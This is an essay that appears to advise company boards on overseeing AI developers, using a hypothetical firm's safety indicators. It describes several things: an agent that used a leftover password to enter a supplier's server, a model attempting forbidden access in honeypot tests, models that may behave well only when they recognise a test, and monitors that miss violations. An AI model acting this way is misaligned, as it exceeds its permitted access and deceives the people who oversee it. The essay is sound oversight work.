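Larkfield's monitors caught 51 of 60, or 85%. With so few tests, their true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 92%. Monitors that catch 90% in the long run would still miss nine or more out of 60 about one time in seven. A result below the limit should therefore trigger a larger test within two weeks. If the monitors also fail that test, the company restricts what its agents can reach until it has repaired the monitors.

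The auditors can plant only violations they have thought of. OpenAI checked its monitors differently, against cases that employees had reported independently, and Blockchain News reported that the monitors had caught them all. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and monitors may miss the same subtle cases that employees do.

Detection can also get worse when a company introduces a new model, even if the monitors stay the same. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted Astra's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist was "deeply worried" by the trend.

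This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose each model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's violations but only 40 of Astra's. The flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. The real drop in detection may have been much smaller, and Astra also behaved better in other tests. But a director would need each model's detection rate to know how much of the fall in flags came from better behaviour.

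### Failures, delays and repairs

A containment failure happens when an agent reaches something outside the environment its developer meant it to stay in. In a near miss, the agent gets past one control but another stops it. Larkfield's security team identifies both kinds of incident from its logs and outsiders' complaints. An auditor then reclassifies a sample to check whether managers have labelled failures as near misses.

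Larkfield had one containment failure, when an agent used a leftover password to enter a supplier's server. Any failure triggers an immediate alert to the committee and stops the activity. Containment failure is an accountability indicator because it is counted whether or not anyone suffered harm.

Near misses rose from six to 14, partly because Larkfield was watching more of its agents' work. If agents behaved the same whether or not anyone monitored them, the true totals would have been about eight last quarter and 15 this quarter. The extra monitoring explains only a small part of the increase, and the committee should ask about the rest. But it shouldn't set a limit on near misses, because that would give staff a reason to report fewer of them, as happened at the refinery that paid managers for fewer reported leaks.

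A quarter without containment failures would also be weak evidence of safety. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that risk can keep rising until a disaster happens, so the absence of one so far is only modestly reassuring.

For escalation, Larkfield measures the time from when someone first noticed an event to when the committee heard about it. The five events took three, five, nine and 20 hours and 14 days. The median of nine hours would look acceptable despite the 14-day delay, and the average of about three days isn't close to any of the five times. The report therefore gives the committee the longest time and lists the others in an appendix.

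An auditor compares the committee's alerts with internal messages and logs. The delay has to be measured from when someone first sees the event, even if they think it is harmless. Otherwise, a team like OpenAI's on-call staff could find agents' messages and misjudge them, and the delay would never be counted. This is an accountability indicator because managers can set up the reporting route in advance. After any late alert, the auditor tells the committee where the news was held up.

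The clock doesn't count the time before anyone noticed the problem. Larkfield should report that interval too once investigators have worked it out, but as background data. Better investigations may find earlier signs, which would lengthen the interval, and managers shouldn't look worse for investigating well.

Larkfield had 40 safety fixes due this quarter and completed 31. In the 78% completion rate, a broken access control counts the same as a missing form, so the indicator counts only overdue high-severity fixes. There are three, and the oldest is 97 days late. The company measures lateness from the original due date so that managers can't clear the list by moving deadlines. An auditor also tests some of the fixes that teams have marked complete.

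This is an accountability indicator, since managers assign the people who do the repairs. If a high-severity fix is overdue, the activity it protects has to stop unless a named executive grants an exception.

An exception is written permission to continue without meeting a safety rule. It states who approved it, why, and when it expires. The number of expired exceptions still in use is an accountability indicator with a limit of zero, and work under an expired exception stops the same day.

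The total number of exceptions is background data. Larkfield's rise from three exceptions to seven could mean that managers are under pressure to release a model, or that one rule is badly written. Neither figure includes unrecorded exceptions, some of which an auditor can find by comparing the company's releases with its approvals.

### Staff, computing power and disagreements

Larkfield has filled 46 of its 60 planned safety posts (77%), and its safety teams used 71% of their planned computing power. These figures come from personnel, finance and computing records. They are background data because they measure effort, not results, and a manager can improve them by calling an ordinary engineer a safety engineer. If either figure stays below 80% for two quarters, management has to list the safety work it postponed, and the committee decides whether any release should wait for that work.

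Staff concerns come from the confidential channel and from emails to managers. The number of concerns means very little on its own. Larkfield's rose from four to nine, but people may have become more willing to speak, because the share of staff who said in an anonymous survey that they felt comfortable raising a concern also rose, from 70% to 81%. The committee's staff read every concern, and the directors read a few in full. No number of concerns counts as a breach, but a sudden fall leads to interviews with employees. Complaints about an executive go directly to the committee's chair.

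The last item lists findings that management disputes, with each side's case in its own words. For example, Larkfield's auditors think the company's safety tests need monitoring, while management thinks isolating them from the internet is enough. The committee has to decide each dispute and record its reasons.

The number of disputes is only background data, because a company with none may have excellent controls or timid auditors. If the board set a target of zero, auditors would feel pressure to agree. Auditors may also soften a finding before it reaches the list, so the committee should be able to ask for earlier drafts. All twelve companies scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

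### How much a clean test result shows

Directors can easily read too much into a test with no failures. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it passes n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tests, p is about 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

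| Independent tests with no failures | Highest failure rate still open at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | About 30,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 100 |

The model may never fail, so this doesn't mean that it fails 1% of the time. But a model that failed once in every 100 uses would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. A model that failed once in every 1,000 uses would have about a 74% chance, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

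Whether 1,000 failures are tolerable depends on what a failure is, which could be anything from a rude answer to usable help with a weapon. Directors should also ask how often people will use the model before they accept a test result as reassuring.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If testers wrote ten scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, the board might learn little more from the 300 results than from ten. Ten tests without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of about 26%.

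OpenAI's evidence on Astra includes a clean result of this kind. OpenAI based a set of "honeypots", tests that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI didn't give the number of tests in its announcement. Even ten would show that Astra behaved differently from Sol, because a model that tried 56% of the time would have almost no chance of ten clean results. But OpenAI would need about 3,000 independent tests, all clean, to bring the highest plausible rate for Astra down to 0.1%.

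The evidence is even weaker if the model recognises tests, because it may behave well only when it detects one. Suppose it recognises 240 of 300 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 60 are evidence about ordinary use, and 60 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of about 5%, or nearly 50,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognised all 300, the results would set no limit on how often it might fail in ordinary use.

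Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test "significantly" more often than earlier models. OpenAI listed awareness of tests among the limitations of its alignment results for Astra. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would, so these findings don't show that either model was hiding anything. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

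Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic tried out Claude Opus 4.8 internally and built test environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. The results looked good, though he wasn't sure he would call this a mitigation. A board can also compare test results with what monitors find in real use, if it knows how much those monitors miss.

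### Quarterly reports, release papers and immediate alerts

A quarterly report is too slow to alert the board to a containment failure and too general to inform a decision about one model. Larkfield's committee therefore also gets two other kinds of document.

The board receives the pre-release paper at least ten working days before a planned launch. It contains the model's risk indicators and the matching control indicators, the tests the company planned but didn't finish, and any exceptions. It also includes the outside evaluators' comments, unedited by management. Management has to ask the board for approval, conditional approval or more time.

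Suppose Larkfield's next model solves 63% of the hacking tasks, crossing the threshold. The company's framework then requires that no more than 1% of attempts to get forbidden help succeed. Testers make 2,000 varied attempts, and 30 succeed, or 1.5%. The true rate is probably between 1% and 2%, so the model is unlikely to have missed the standard through bad luck. The committee can delay the release or limit access to vetted customers until a new test meets the standard.

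A director can apply this rule without judging whether the safeguards feel strong enough. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having numerical thresholds for such safeguards, so their boards may have no similar rule to apply. A fixed number could go out of date, so the committee can revise it between releases, but it shouldn't do so during the two weeks before a launch.

The immediate alert follows escalation rules like those that would have warned OpenAI's committee before the Hugging Face attack. It goes to the committee's chair and staff on the same day and can be four sentences long. It should cover what happened, when someone first noticed it, what the company has stopped and what nobody knows yet. Staff don't have to find the cause before sending it. When Larkfield's agent entered a supplier's server, the company would send an alert that day and include the incident in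 the next quarterly report. If Larkfield planned to release the same model, it would have to explain in the pre-release paper what had changed since.

### What developers already publish

A board could take some of these figures almost directly from a system card. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on malicious use of coding agents, influence operations that an agent runs by itself, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack an agent. OpenAI has published refusal rates, honeypot results and the scope of its monitoring, which covers all customer use of Astra that involves tools.

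But these documents mostly cover models, whereas Larkfield's accountability indicators are mostly about the company. Developers don't appear to publish regular figures for overdue safety fixes, expired exceptions, unfilled safety posts or how long news takes to reach directors. OpenAI disclosed some dates for the Hugging Face attack, but only in response to that incident. Companies may track these figures privately and needn't publish all of them, but their boards should be able to see them.

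System cards also offer boards a useful practice, which is to show the old figure, the new figure and the reason for a correction, even when the change is small. In a revised card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% because an improved check had found three more answers that the model had reached in ways the test didn't intend.

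A board needs the same rule for its own indicators. If management changes how it measures something, the committee should approve the change and see the old and new versions side by side for a year. Otherwise it could mistake a new definition for an improvement. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments in their frameworks without clearly explaining why. xAI, for example, changed "would" to "may" in several places, and Google DeepMind removed the names of the three internal councils that had been responsible for its decisions.

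### Overload, expertise and leaks

Larkfield's page has 13 lines, but only six have limits. A part-time director who finds the page too much to read can start with the four lines that are outside their limits, then use the background data to work out why. The committee's staff can keep the supporting detail in an appendix. Someone will want to add a line after every incident, so a yearly review can remove indicators that no longer help anyone make a decision.

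A short page may lead directors to assume that any figure within its limit is fine. Larkfield's monitoring figure was within its limit but hid the most serious gap in the report. Each quarter, the committee should therefore choose one figure that looks good and have an auditor examine it in detail.

Lack of expertise is a more serious problem, but any competent director can understand that a fix is 97 days late or that an exception has expired. Auditors don't always need rare skills either. Gomez and colleagues thought ordinary experience auditing computer security would transfer well to checking access controls and monitoring, and that reviewing governance needs few specialised tools.

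Testing models requires scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways to get past safeguards. A director without technical training can ask how many tests there were and whether the model recognised that it was being tested, but she probably won't notice if the testers chose the wrong dangers to test for. The committee needs at least one member who might notice, and an adviser who doesn't work for management, though even they can't provide a reliable test if none has been invented.

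The third objection is that board papers leak. Directors read them on trains and forward them to assistants, and a document that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals. Auditors face the same conflict, because technical access improves their work but makes leaks more likely. Gomez and colleagues listed tiered access, secure "clean rooms" and time limits on access as possible ways to manage this.

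Larkfield could adapt those ideas for its directors. Every director would learn that 30 of 2,000 attacks had succeeded and how much harm the resulting answers could do. The committee would also learn what kinds of attack worked. Its technical adviser could read the attacks themselves in a secure room, without taking a copy.

Most directors don't need the working attack to decide whether to delay a release. But managers could use secrecy to keep an embarrassing finding from the board. Larkfield's rule should let managers decide where a committee member or the adviser reads a document, but not let them refuse access to it.
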